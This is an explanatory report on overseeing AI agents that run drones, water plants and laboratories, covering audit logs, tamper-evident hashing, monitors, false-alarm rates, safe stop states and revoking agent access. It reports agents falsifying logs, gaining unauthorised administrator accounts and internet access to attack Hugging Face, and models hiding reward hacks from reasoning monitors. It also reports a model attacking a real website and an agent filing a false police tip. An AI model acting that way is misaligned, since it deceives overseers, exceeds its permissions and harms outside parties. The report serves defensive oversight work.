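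In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, its Australian counterpart and other agencies published similar guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that run physical processes. The guidance advises against letting large language models make safety decisions there, and calls for human oversight and failsafes. It also recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI system, so that the AI doesn't need permanent access to that network. The water plant could follow this advice and still get pump recommendations from its agent, but it would lose most of the convenience of letting the agent enter them. The guidance is voluntary, and each plant has to choose its own limits.

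Fixed limits work less well in laboratories. A controller can cap the temperature and pressure in a reaction vessel, but this doesn't stop an agent from making a poison, which may form under the same ordinary conditions as a medicine. A laboratory therefore also has to check what its agent orders and which procedures it requests. The problem is milder in industrial plants, but an agent can still wear out a pump by switching it on and off every minute without breaking any limit.

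### Who sees what, and when

| Domain | What the system records | Who sees it live | Who sees it only after harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | Identity, position, speed and control station | Anyone in range with a receiver, though only authorities can look up the owner | Investigators, if a receiver stored the broadcast |
| Driverless cars | Sensor data, position, faults and requests for help | The company's staff | NHTSA, within five days of the company learning of a serious crash |
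| Robots | Movements and faults, plus each command and check if the robot has a layer like the one above | The site's staff and sometimes the manufacturer | The workplace safety regulator: in the US, within 8 hours of a death or 24 hours of a hospital admission |
| Plants and laboratories | Sensor readings, alarms and changes to settings | The control room or laboratory staff | Accident investigators: a US rule from 2020 gave operators 8 hours to report a serious chemical release |

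California's reports on braking and system failures are an exception to the last column, because the DMV receives them even if nobody was hurt. A factory or water plant could similarly count how often a limit overrides its agent. If a limit at a water plant normally overrides the agent twice a month and then does so twenty times in a month, something is wrong with the agent, even though the water is still safe.

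To act on that count, the plant has to know which commands came from the agent, but many industrial controllers can't identify the sender. Modbus, a common protocol for sending them commands, dates from 1979 and includes no proof of who sent a message. As with a shared account, the plant's records then don't show who issued each command. The plant could route the agent's commands through a gateway that checks the agent's credential and records each command. Operators could also cut the agent off at the gateway.

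## Recording what an agent does and detecting danger in time

A gateway that records every command from the water plant's agent could show that the agent raised the chlorine dose at 03:12, but it wouldn't show why or alert anyone. Investigators need a fuller activity log to explain the change, and the plant needs a monitor to catch it before the water reaches the town.

### What a log has to contain

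Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, propose recording an agent's objectives, constraints, permissions and settings before it acts. While the agent runs, the log would also include its actions, tool calls, intermediate results and interactions with outside systems, along with every human approval, override or correction. The design is untested, and its worked example is an agent that answers customers' emails.

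The log of an agent that controls machinery also needs to record what the machine did, because a drone can acknowledge an order to climb and then fail to climb. A useful log for the delivery firm's dispatcher would contain the following.

| Entry | Use during a flight | Use after an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as orders, forecasts and staff instructions | Reveals an out-of-date forecast | Separates bad data from a bad decision |
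| Tool calls and their results | Reveals requests to systems the agent doesn't normally use | Shows which outside service gave a wrong answer |
| Commands to the drone, with its telemetry | Reveals a drone that isn't following its route | Separates the agent's error from a mechanical fault |
| Approvals and overrides | Confirms that a person cleared a risky flight | Shows who approved it and what they knew |
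| Versions of the model, software and settings | Lets the firm ground only the affected drones | Lets engineers rebuild the system as it was |
| Identifier of the running copy | Shows which credential to revoke | Leads to the operator |
| Time | Puts events from different systems in order | Shows how long each response took |

Small clock errors can make such a record unreliable. If the dispatcher's clock runs three seconds ahead of the drone's, the log may show the drone turning before it received the command. At 15 metres per second, the same error would misplace the drone by 45 metres. The firm therefore has to synchronise its clocks and record any drift.

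The log has to store the model's output as well as its input. Engineers can't reliably recover a decision by running the agent again, because a language model may respond differently to the same input.

Cheng and colleagues show a sample log in which an email agent pauses for a person's approval. A language model determined that the condition for asking, "after email is generated", had been met, and the log recorded its reason. The recorded reason helps an investigator, but relying on a model to trigger approval is risky when the agent controls a valve. If the model wrongly determined that the condition had not been met, nobody would be asked. A fixed rule should determine when a dangerous command needs approval, and the log should record that the rule ran.

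### Making tampering visible

A log is tamper-evident if nobody can change it without leaving a trace. The usual method links the entries with a hash function, *H*, which turns any text into a short value. In practice, nobody can find a different text that gives the same value. Each entry's value depends on the entry and on the value before it:

*hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)*

If someone alters entry 500, *h₅₀₀* changes and so does every later value. An intruder with full control of the log could recalculate them all, so the delivery firm might send the latest value to its insurer every minute. The intruder could then avoid detection only by limiting changes to entries added since the last value was sent. If an older entry were changed, the recalculated values wouldn't match the insurer's copy. The insurer receives only short values, so it learns nothing about the flights.

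This method reveals later changes, but an agent that writes its own log can enter something false from the start, and every value in the chain will still match. *Who Can Say No?* reported that agents falsified their logs during evaluations in July 2026. A part of the system that the agent can't alter, such as the flight-control server, should therefore write the entries.

The log should also be on a machine that the agent can't reach, because an administrator can usually edit or delete the logs on the system they control. After the Hugging Face attack that same month, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created in its internal systems.

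### What sampling saves and loses

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that recording every model call, reasoning step and tool call would make storage and processing impractically expensive. They point to network security, where companies learned to record samples, such as one data packet in 1,000. This cuts the volume by 99.9% and still reveals large patterns. If an attack sends 5,000 packets, the chance of recording at least one is

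*1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%*

A single command can open a valve. Sampling with a 0.1% chance of recording any given packet would nearly always miss that command, which is the entry investigators most need.

Commands are usually the smallest part of the data. If the water plant's agent sends 200 one-kilobyte commands a day, a year of them takes up about 73 megabytes. The delivery firm's telemetry is larger but manageable. If 200 drones each send ten 200-byte messages a second around the clock, they produce about 35 gigabytes a day. Video at 4 megabits a second from each drone would add about 8.6 terabytes a day, 250 times as much.

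The firm can therefore keep every command, approval and telemetry message, and store less video. It could save one frame every ten seconds and keep full video only around an alarm or a sudden movement, much as driverless cars save the last 30 seconds before a crash. However, a problem that develops slowly may never trigger full video. If a camera lens gradually fogs over and causes a crash, the firm may have little footage from the preceding weeks, when it could have cleaned the lens.

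Another obstacle besides storage is that several companies often hold the data and don't share it, as Srikumar and Nguyen note. They call for a common format that records which model ran, which tools it used and what data it accessed, with limits on who may see the records and for how long. For physical agents, the format would also need to include commands and telemetry. Otherwise, investigators of a drone crash would still have to match commands to telemetry by hand.

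### Rules, anomaly detection and AI monitors

The simplest monitors apply fixed rules. One might raise an alarm whenever a drone flies above 400 feet or an agent uses a credential that doesn't belong to it. Such rules run quickly and need little computing power, and a supervisor can see exactly why an alarm went off, but they can't detect a danger that nobody wrote a rule for.

Anomaly detection looks for departures from normal behaviour. If the dispatcher usually sends 12 drones an hour to a district, with a standard deviation of 3, then 40 in an hour is more than nine standard deviations above average. The monitor can flag this without a rule written for it. But it would also raise an alarm on the busiest shopping day of the year, when 40 drones might be reasonable.

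Gradual change is harder to catch. If an agent's flights over a school increased by 5% a week, a monitor that recalculates "normal" every week would adapt to the increase. After 14 weeks, the flights would have nearly doubled without any single week looking strange. Comparing each week with a fixed period from when the agent was approved would expose the trend.

AI models can assess actions whose risk depends on context. Given the clerk's instruction, "clear the backlog by six", a language model could detect that the dispatcher responded by shortening the safety checks. Cheng and colleagues suggest combining the methods, with fixed rules for clearly forbidden actions and a language model for ambiguous ones.

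Companies already use AI monitors to stop actions before they happen. After incidents in its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts activity into categories, to recognise when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI offers an "auto-review" mode in Codex, its coding agent, in which another model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions and can block them or ask the user to confirm them. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested from the Hugging Face incident, though an agent that keeps trying may need only one action that the reviewer misses.

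A monitor for agents that control machinery needs a safe way to respond to danger as well as a good detector. Ending the task works well for a coding agent, but ending it while an agent is landing a drone could cause the accident the monitor was meant to prevent.

### Sending only suspicious actions to the expensive check

Partnership on AI warns that monitoring an AI agent can cost about as much as running it. Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which check a model's output for policy violations, originally added 23% to the computing cost. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a lightweight check on everything and reserving more compute-intensive analysis for the small share it flags.

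The saving follows from a simple formula:

*extra cost = cost of the cheap check + share flagged × cost of the full check*

For example, a lightweight check that adds 0.5% and flags 2% of traffic would bring the total to 0.5% + 0.02 × 23%, or about 0.96%. If it flagged 20%, the total would be 5.1%. An agent that works with dangerous machinery all day might well trigger that many flags, because many of its ordinary commands would look risky to a general-purpose filter.

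Two-stage checking also saves time, because only flagged actions have to wait for the full check. If that check takes two seconds, a pump can usually tolerate the delay, but a drone flying at 15 metres per second travels 30 metres in that time.

The main weakness is that the full check never examines actions that the first check doesn't flag. An operator should therefore also send a random sample of unflagged actions to the full check. This wouldn't catch many individual dangers, but it would show how often the first check misses something.

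### What happens when training penalises written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A monitor that reads this text, often called a chain of thought, can get an early warning of danger. Several seconds before launching a drone, for example, an AI dispatcher might write that it will skip the wind check to meet a deadline. This works only as long as the model writes down what it is actually doing.

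In October 2026, Google reported on a training run in which a penalty for "reward hacks" was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). In a reward hack, a model earns credit by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the frequency of words related to hacking fell by 61% over the course of training, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

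An operator who tracked only the hacking-related words would have concluded that the model was improving. A monitor that caught every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning, and no others, would have missed about one in nine shortcuts at the start and more than one in three at the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number missed would have roughly quadrupled.

The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run that Google examined, where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, so the penalty is the most likely cause of the change. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

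Other kinds of training can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* replicated earlier experiments with openly available models and used a penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour. The penalty did not specifically target the reasoning, yet some models learned to cheat while writing as if they were honestly solving the problem.

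Models also differ in how well they can control what they write. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this ability than all current models. The test didn't exist when Google released the model, so its first users could not have known this. Some reasoning may not appear as text at all, which would leave less for a monitor to read. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that works outside the usual step-by-step reasoning.

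Even honest reasoning can mislead a monitor if the model has false information. Anthropic searched 481 million records of past model activity and found four models that had reached the open internet during security tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The instructions had described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the connection. One model attacked a real company's website in four runs. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning would have taken the attack for an exercise and missed the evidence in its network connections that the target was real.

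Reading the reasoning is still worthwhile. When Anthropic edited one of those records to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. A monitor should catch that acknowledgement. It should raise an alarm when the reasoning is worrying, and still run the other checks when the reasoning looks innocent. With a physical agent, those checks can use telemetry, such as a drone's position over a motorway, which doesn't depend on how the dispatcher described the route.

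An operator who buys a model can't see how its developer trained it, so the purchase contract should require the developer to disclose any training that scored the model's written reasoning.

### Why a good monitor still raises thousands of false alarms

Dangerous actions are rare, which means that even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. The following figures are illustrative. A large operator's agents take 10 million actions a day, of which 10 are dangerous. The monitor catches 99% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

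*dangerous actions caught: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 a day*

*false alarms: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 a day*

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. At five minutes each, the false alarms would take about 830 hours a day to review, which is full-time work for 104 people on eight-hour shifts. An alarm would arrive every nine seconds on average, day and night.

Reviewers under that pressure make mistakes. Srikumar and Nguyen report that security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, that 71% of security staff experience burnout, and that they routinely miss critical signals. A reviewer who has dismissed 999 alarms in a row probably won't look closely at the next one. The monitor's 99% detection rate would then be a poor measure of how many dangerous actions people stop.

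The assumption of 10 dangerous actions in 10 million is in a realistic range for software agents. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarises Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that automated monitoring found unauthorised data transfers in less than 0.0002% of the model's responses, or fewer than 20 in 10 million. It found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01%, or fewer than 1,000 in 10 million. Both figures include only what the monitoring found, and neither covers agents that run machinery.

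A more careful check could then examine only the flagged actions. In this example, it confirms 95% of the dangerous ones and mistakes 1% of the harmless ones for dangerous.

| | First check only | With the added check |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions caught per day | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Dangerous actions missed per year | about 37 | about 217 |
| False alarms per day | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| Review time per day | about 830 hours | about 9 hours |
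| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 12 |

The review now takes about nine hours a day instead of 830. The operator would still need about five people to have someone on duty at all times, but those people would have time to investigate each alarm. However, the system misses about 180 more dangerous actions a year. That may be acceptable if the actions are reversible or if overworked reviewers would have missed more than that anyway, but not if each missed action could poison a town. For actions that dangerous, the operator should hold the command until a person has reviewed it, even if the careful check classifies it as harmless.

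The improvement also depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If both use similar models, the careful check may misjudge the same harmless actions as the first. If it wrongly confirmed 20% of them instead of 1%, about 2,000 false alarms would remain, requiring 167 hours of review. A check based on telemetry is less likely than a second language model to repeat the first model's mistakes.

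Checking fewer actions also reduces false alarms. If limits on the agents' tools and permissions left only 1 million of the 10 million actions to check, the first check would raise about 1,000 false alarms with no change in its accuracy.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face noticed the July 2026 attack on its systems before OpenAI, whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company detected the intrusion and analysed it largely with its own AI. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were carrying out the attack.

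OpenAI did have earlier warnings, which its technical report describes. The agents' message board was in a shared software store.

| Date in 2026 | What people or tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents were still using the board a month later |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity on the internal network | On-call staff traced it to a test and advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary |
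| 5 July | An alert followed a crash of the software store | Staff found that agents had gained administrator control, took the store offline and added restrictions; tests resumed on 7 July |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face detected the attack of 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face published its disclosure |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

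The agents regained internet access on 8 July, 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to link them to the attack. That alert concerned later activity in OpenAI's own systems, not the attack. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which confirmed the match. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

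Each team had part of the evidence, but nobody had put it together. This was a bigger problem than a shortage of alarms. The June alert came two weeks before the attack, and staff correctly identified the test behind it, but they treated the activity as part of a security exercise, where suspicious behaviour is normal. In July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

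The volume of activity made detection harder. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports about 17,600 agent actions, most of which failed. Failed attempts look like minor errors when seen one at a time, but they are useful warnings if a monitor groups them by agent and purpose.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of written reasoning and says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack. That is plausible, but OpenAI designed the expansion knowing about this incident, so the claim doesn't show how well the system would catch a different one. Google's finding also points to a risk in OpenAI's plan to use additional reward models to discourage unsafe behaviour during training. If those models score the written reasoning, they could weaken the monitor that reads it.

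A change in what staff must do after an alarm may matter more. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, it expects them to pause the activity. Under that rule, the June alert might have stopped the test, because staff would have had to show that the alarm was false before continuing. An hour is reasonable for an experiment on a server but may be too long for a drone, which would cover 54 kilometres in that time at 15 metres per second.

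### Two months in Philadelphia and two hours at Meta

Another agent's mistake went undetected for much longer. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The department's filtering marked the tip as spam, which limited the damage. Anthropic found the incident and disclosed it on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

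The false tip was a single message on an ordinary web form, so it involved no crash, stolen password or burst of traffic. A monitor looking for attacks would have had little reason to flag it. A rule that blocked submissions to real organisations during tests would have caught it immediately. Anthropic responded more broadly by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Meta caught its March 2026 data exposure much faster, after two hours. Srikumar and Nguyen don't say whether a person or a monitor detected it. If an employee happened to see the data, neither Meta nor a company copying its approach could count on catching the next exposure as quickly.

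All three incidents involved software, and some physical failures would be easier to detect. A drone that leaves its route shows up in telemetry within seconds, and people nearby will notice if it crashes. Other physical failures are more like the false tip. If the water plant's agent lowered the chlorine dose slightly each night, every command could stay within the limits and the water would look the same. The plant's best chance of noticing would be to check its downstream chlorine sensor against a fixed standard.

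## Stopping an agent without causing further harm

Stopping an agent and making its machine safe are separate tasks that sometimes conflict. Suppose the chlorine sensor at the water plant shows that the agent has been lowering the dose night after night. Switching off the agent would prevent further cuts, but the pumps would keep running at the agent's last setting, and the town would keep drinking under-treated water until someone restored the dose.

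### From asking permission to catching the machine

An operator can step in gently or forcefully. The table runs from mild to severe, with rough estimates of the time each step takes.

| Step | How fast it acts | What it needs | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for approval | Holds the next action at once, but the answer may take seconds or hours | Someone on duty, and an action that can wait | Deadlines; a hovering drone's battery reserve |
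| Slow down | Seconds | A controller that accepts a lower speed limit | Traffic flow: another driver may hit a car that crawls along a freeway |
| Remove a tool | At the agent's next request | A gateway between the agent and the tool | Half-finished tasks, such as a tank that is still filling |
| Revoke credentials | Seconds if every system checks online; otherwise not until the credential expires | A separate credential for each agent | The agent's ability to send a useful command, such as "land" |
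| Bring the machine to a safe state | Seconds for a robot arm, minutes for a drone, hours for some plants | Working power, sensors and controls, and a plan | Deliveries, a batch of product, a lane of traffic |
| Cut power | Under a second | A switch that the agent can't reach | Anything that needs power to stay safe |
| Intercept physically | Minutes to arrive, then seconds | Equipment nearby, and legal authority to use it | The machine, and whatever it lands on |

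Approval suits a work order, which can wait overnight, much better than a drone in flight, so the dispatcher should ask for approval before launch. Many organisations don't require approval everywhere they think they should. *AI agent governance has an off switch problem* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a November 2026 survey of 214 leaders by NewCore, which sells identity-management tools. Half of them named at least one action that their agents could take without sign-off but that should need it. NewCore's chief executive blames controls that offer only "allow" or "block", because blocking everything doubtful would bring work to a halt. NewCore has a commercial interest in that explanation, but it is also a fair argument for having several steps available.

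The order of the steps matters. If the delivery firm revoked the dispatcher's credential while drones were in the air, it would block the command to land along with every other command. The supervisors therefore need their own credential for recalling drones, and the autopilots must be able to land without receiving any command.

Physical interception is the last resort partly because it is slow. An interceptor drone flying at 40 metres per second and starting one kilometre behind a target flying at 20 metres per second needs 50 seconds to catch it, and the target covers another kilometre in that time. A net with a parachute can bring the target down gently. A radio jammer only cuts the target's link, and the drone then does whatever its maker or operator programmed it to do when the link is lost. The jammer may also disrupt other people's radios.

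### Why "off" is often the dangerous choice

Cutting power is a good way to stop a conveyor belt or a bench saw, but a bad way to stop a drone in flight. If a 5-kilogram drone loses power at a height of 60 metres, it falls for about 3.5 seconds and hits the ground at about 34 metres per second, ignoring air resistance. The fall alone gives it about 2,900 joules of kinetic energy, nearly 37 times the figure behind the drone registration threshold. If it was flying at 20 metres per second, it would also travel about 70 metres forward as it fell, whereas braking at 5 metres per second squared would have stopped it in 40 metres.

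The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines defines three categories of stop. In category 0, the machine loses power immediately. In category 1, it comes to a controlled stop before losing power. In category 2, it comes to a controlled stop and stays powered. A robot arm with an electric gripper may need category 2 for an ordinary pause, because without power it could drop what it is holding.

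Qin and colleagues point out that a blocked message in a software system leaves nothing behind, whereas an interrupted robot still has joint positions, contact forces and people nearby. Interrupting it can also have effects that can't be reversed, such as a dropped object.

Chemical reactors are harder to stop safely. Some reactions produce their own heat, so turning off the heater doesn't stop them, and turning off all the equipment also stops the cooling. In December 2007, a reactor at T2 Laboratories in Florida exploded and killed four people. Investigators concluded that its cooling had most likely failed during a batch.

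A driverless car that stops where it is may block a lane, an ambulance or a railway crossing. Pulling over is usually better, but not always. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car hit her and stopped. It then pulled over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had misjudged the type of collision, and the safe state would have been to stay put.

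### Choosing the safe state in advance

The operator and the manufacturer have to choose a safe state in advance for each machine and each phase of its operation, because nobody can work this out during an emergency. They can start by identifying what could still hurt someone after the agent stops, such as height, speed, heat, pressure or a suspended load. They can then establish what the machine needs to remove that hazard and whether it will still be available after the stop. A drone, for example, needs battery power and somewhere to land. A reactor needs cooling water for as long as the reaction lasts, which means a pump with its own power supply.

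The machine also needs stored instructions for what to do if it loses its link, because a supervisor cannot send them after the link is lost. The following choices would be reasonable for the machines discussed so far.

| Machine and phase | Safe state | On losing the link |
|---|---|---|
| Drone on its pad | Motors off | Stay on the ground |
| Drone in level flight | Brake and hover briefly, then land at the nearest prepared site | Wait a few seconds, then fly a stored route to that site |
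| Drone descending to a garden | Land if the ground is clear; otherwise climb and leave | The same, using its own camera |
| Driverless car in a city street | Parked out of traffic | Drive to a parking place using its own sensors |
| Driverless car on a freeway | On the shoulder or off at the next exit | The same |
| Robot arm holding a load near a person | Still, with brakes on and grip closed | The same |
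| Water plant in normal operation | A fixed dose per litre that technicians have approved | Local controllers apply that dose |
| Reactor in mid-reaction | Feed closed, cooling and stirring on | Local controllers do this |

Many small drones return to their starting point by default, which is a poor choice in a city. The drone that hit the Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis was probably returning to its operator. A stored route should avoid tall buildings, and the firm has to update it when someone puts up a crane.

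The waiting time before a drone reacts to a lost link is a compromise. Radio links often drop out for a second or two, and a delivery drone that diverted every time would rarely complete a delivery. But at 20 metres per second, a drone that waits 30 seconds flies 600 metres while no one can redirect it. A wait of a few seconds in open country, and less near an airport, seems sensible, provided the drone can still avoid obstacles by itself.

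A safe state for one drone may not be safe for 200. Suppose the firm recalls all 200 to a depot with ten landing pads, each of which can take one drone a minute. The last drones would land after 20 minutes, so if every drone had 15 minutes of battery left, 50 would run out of power while waiting. The firm therefore has to spread a recalled fleet over several sites, and it should fly no more drones at once than it can land in time.

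Attackers could also fake a recall to ground the fleet, or to bring a drone down where an accomplice is waiting for the parcel. Recall orders therefore need a digital signature that the drone can verify without an internet connection. With a warehouse robot, however, anyone standing beside it should be able to press the red stop button without logging in, because someone could lose a hand if the stop is delayed, while an unnecessary stop only interrupts work for a few minutes.

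### How far a drone travels before it stops

Suppose drone 117 is flying at 20 metres per second when something goes wrong. It travels at full speed until the order to brake takes effect, and then slows down. With speed *v*, delay *t* and braking rate *a*, the total distance is

*d = v × t + v² / 2a*

If detection and the radio link together take 2.5 seconds and the drone brakes at 5 metres per second squared, then

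*d = 20 × 2.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 50 + 40 = 90 metres*

A drone flying at 20 metres per second travels another 600 metres if it waits 30 seconds for a supervisor. An onboard sensor and autopilot don't need the communications link and might react in half a second.

| Who or what decides | Delay | Distance before braking | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot on the drone | 0.5 s | 10 m | 40 m | 50 m |
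| Program on the ground | 2.5 s | 50 m | 40 m | 90 m |
| Supervisor | 32.5 s | 650 m | 40 m | 690 m |

A better radio or a quicker supervisor would shorten only the distance the drone travels before it starts braking. Flying slower shortens the braking distance too. At 10 metres per second, the ground program could stop the drone in 35 metres instead of 90, so slowing down is a good response to an alarm that nobody has confirmed yet. A heavy parcel or a tailwind lengthens the stopping distance. If the drone could brake only half as hard, it would need 130 metres to stop from its original speed instead of 90.

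The formula also gives the highest safe speed for a given sensor. If the drone's camera reliably recognises a cable 30 metres away, the autopilot can stop the drone in time at speeds up to 15 metres per second. If the drone had to send the picture to the ground and wait for an answer, it could fly no faster than about 9 metres per second.

The drone itself therefore has to handle anything that could cause harm within a few seconds: obstacles, forbidden areas, a failed motor or a lost link. A program on the ground should handle conflicts that a single drone can't see, such as forty drones heading for one roof. Supervisors can make decisions when at least 37 seconds are available, because the drone needs that long to come to a halt if a person decides. They can choose another landing site or ground the fleet because of a storm, but approval for a flight over a festival has to come before the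 drone gets there.

If the ground program enforces the boundary around a school, for example, it must send the order to brake as soon as the drone comes close, and the firm needs a buffer of at least 90 metres around the protected area. A 50-metre buffer would be enough if the drone enforced the boundary on board. Either distance needs an added margin for errors in the drone's measured position.

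The language model shouldn't control the drone's on-board braking. Qin and colleagues trace their approach partly to the Simplex architecture, in which a simple controller that engineers have checked thoroughly can override a more capable one that they haven't. The autopilot can override the dispatcher in the same way. It will sometimes brake unnecessarily, for a plastic bag for example, and nobody can review that decision before it takes effect. If another drone is following at the same speed and gets its braking order from the ground, the gap between them could shrink by as much as 50 metres by the time both have stopped, so the firm must leave enough space between its drones to allow for this.

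### Software agents that come back

Unlike a drone, the agent that dispatches it may be running as thirty copies at once. Suppose a supervisor ends copy D-12/7 because it is sending drones to the wrong roofs. The software that manages the firm's servers is set to keep thirty copies running, so it treats the missing copy as a crash and starts D-12/31 within seconds, with a new credential. Because D-12/7 never finished its job, the job queue assigns the same job to the new copy. If a malicious message in that job hijacked the old copy, it may now hijack the new one.

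The firm should therefore act in a different order. It would first put drones in flight under the supervisors' control, then set the server software not to start new copies and freeze the job queue. After that, it can revoke the credentials of all thirty copies and set the flight-control server to refuse anything from D-12, in case a copy still holds a valid credential. It should end the programs last, after someone has saved their memory and logs for the investigation.

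Delegated credentials also need checking. The dispatcher gave the routing agent at the software house permission to propose routes. If the routing agent's credential depends on the dispatcher's, revoking the dispatcher's should disable both. But a server that checks only the signature and expiry date on the routing agent's credential will accept it until it expires. Agents may also have created their own access, like the 22 administrator accounts that OpenAI found after the Hugging Face attack. Revoking the credentials that the firm issued would leave such accounts working.

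If an engineer restores a server from a backup made before the agent was stopped, the faulty version of the agent may return with its old permissions. The list of revoked credentials has to be stored separately, so that restoring the server doesn't also restore the agent's access.

Many companies also arrange for a second AI model to take over when the first is unavailable, which is sensible during an ordinary outage. But if the AI company has shut the model down because it is dangerous, the dispatcher could switch to an open-weight model on the firm's own servers within a second and keep launching drones. The replacement may be less capable, and perhaps nobody has tested it with aircraft. Switching models after a safety shutdown should require a person's approval.

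The opposite problem is a shutdown without warning while 200 drones are in the air. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, argues that organisations need a plan for this because several bills before the US Congress aim to make AI systems easier to stop. The delivery firm needs the same plan for this as for a lost link, with autopilots that can land every drone when the dispatcher stops sending instructions.

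A badly planned stop can make a software failure worse. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new code on seven of its eight servers, and the old code on the eighth began sending large numbers of unwanted orders. Staff responded by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which made them send unwanted orders too. The firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. No AI agent was involved, but a delivery firm running thirty copies of an agent would have the same difficulty of acting quickly without knowing which copies were faulty.

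### How quickly can organisations revoke access?

In the NewCore survey, as Zorz reports, two out of three leaders said they couldn't cut off an agent in a single step. Most of their firms run at least three sign-in methods, so an agent may appear under a different identity in each system. In most of these firms, an agent can also log in as the employee it is helping. Cutting off the agent can therefore also lock out the employee, which could make operators hesitate.

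Companies that had named an owner for every agent were almost three times as likely to have a single off switch. The survey can't show which came first, and well-run companies may do both. Still, the connection makes sense, because someone has to know where an agent has access before anyone can revoke all of that access at once.

Automatic stops are rarer. A survey by Salt Security, which sells security tools for the interfaces between programs, found that 17.5% of organisations could interrupt agents automatically and 12.5% fully tracked what agents did. Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* adds that 49.8% reported or suspected unauthorised operations. Both vendors profit when customers worry about agent security, so the exact percentages may be unreliable. They also concern ordinary business software, and companies that run heavy machinery may be better prepared.

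These figures are shares of organisations and don't show how long it takes to stop an agent. An operator can measure that with a drill. The operator gives the order to stop, has the agent keep sending harmless test commands, and records when the last system stops accepting them. If a technician has to remove the agent's access to five systems one at a time, and each takes four minutes, the agent keeps some access for 20 minutes, long enough for a drone flying at 20 metres per second to travel 24 kilometres.

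### Microsoft's draft rule that models must accept shutdown

A developer can also try to train models that don't resist being stopped. Microsoft AI published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own MAI models on 14 September 2026, opening a six-week consultation. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) explains that, under the draft, these models must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, or hide their actions from auditors. A model working on its own must have an agreed stopping condition. Once it reaches that condition, it may not continue or restart without renewed authorisation.

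The draft also requires a model to fail its task if succeeding would meaningfully violate the code. The delivery firm's dispatcher, if it followed this rule, would leave parcels undelivered rather than look for a way around closed airspace. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, notes that any agents to which a model delegates work must also honour shutdown. This requirement addresses only part of the problem with copies and delegated credentials, because another company's weather agent may run on a model that Microsoft didn't train.

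With physical machines, failing a task has to include bringing the machine to its safe state. Otherwise, a dispatcher that gave up on a delivery halfway would leave a drone in the air. If a supervisor orders the dispatcher to shut down while a drone is landing beside a road, the dispatcher should be free to warn about the drone, as long as the warning doesn't delay the shutdown.

Hennis notes that the draft code doesn't cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts, and that Microsoft was not yet using it to train its own models. A revised version, due towards the end of the year, is meant to guide development from 2027. Microsoft says the code doesn't guarantee how its models behave today or replace other safety processes.

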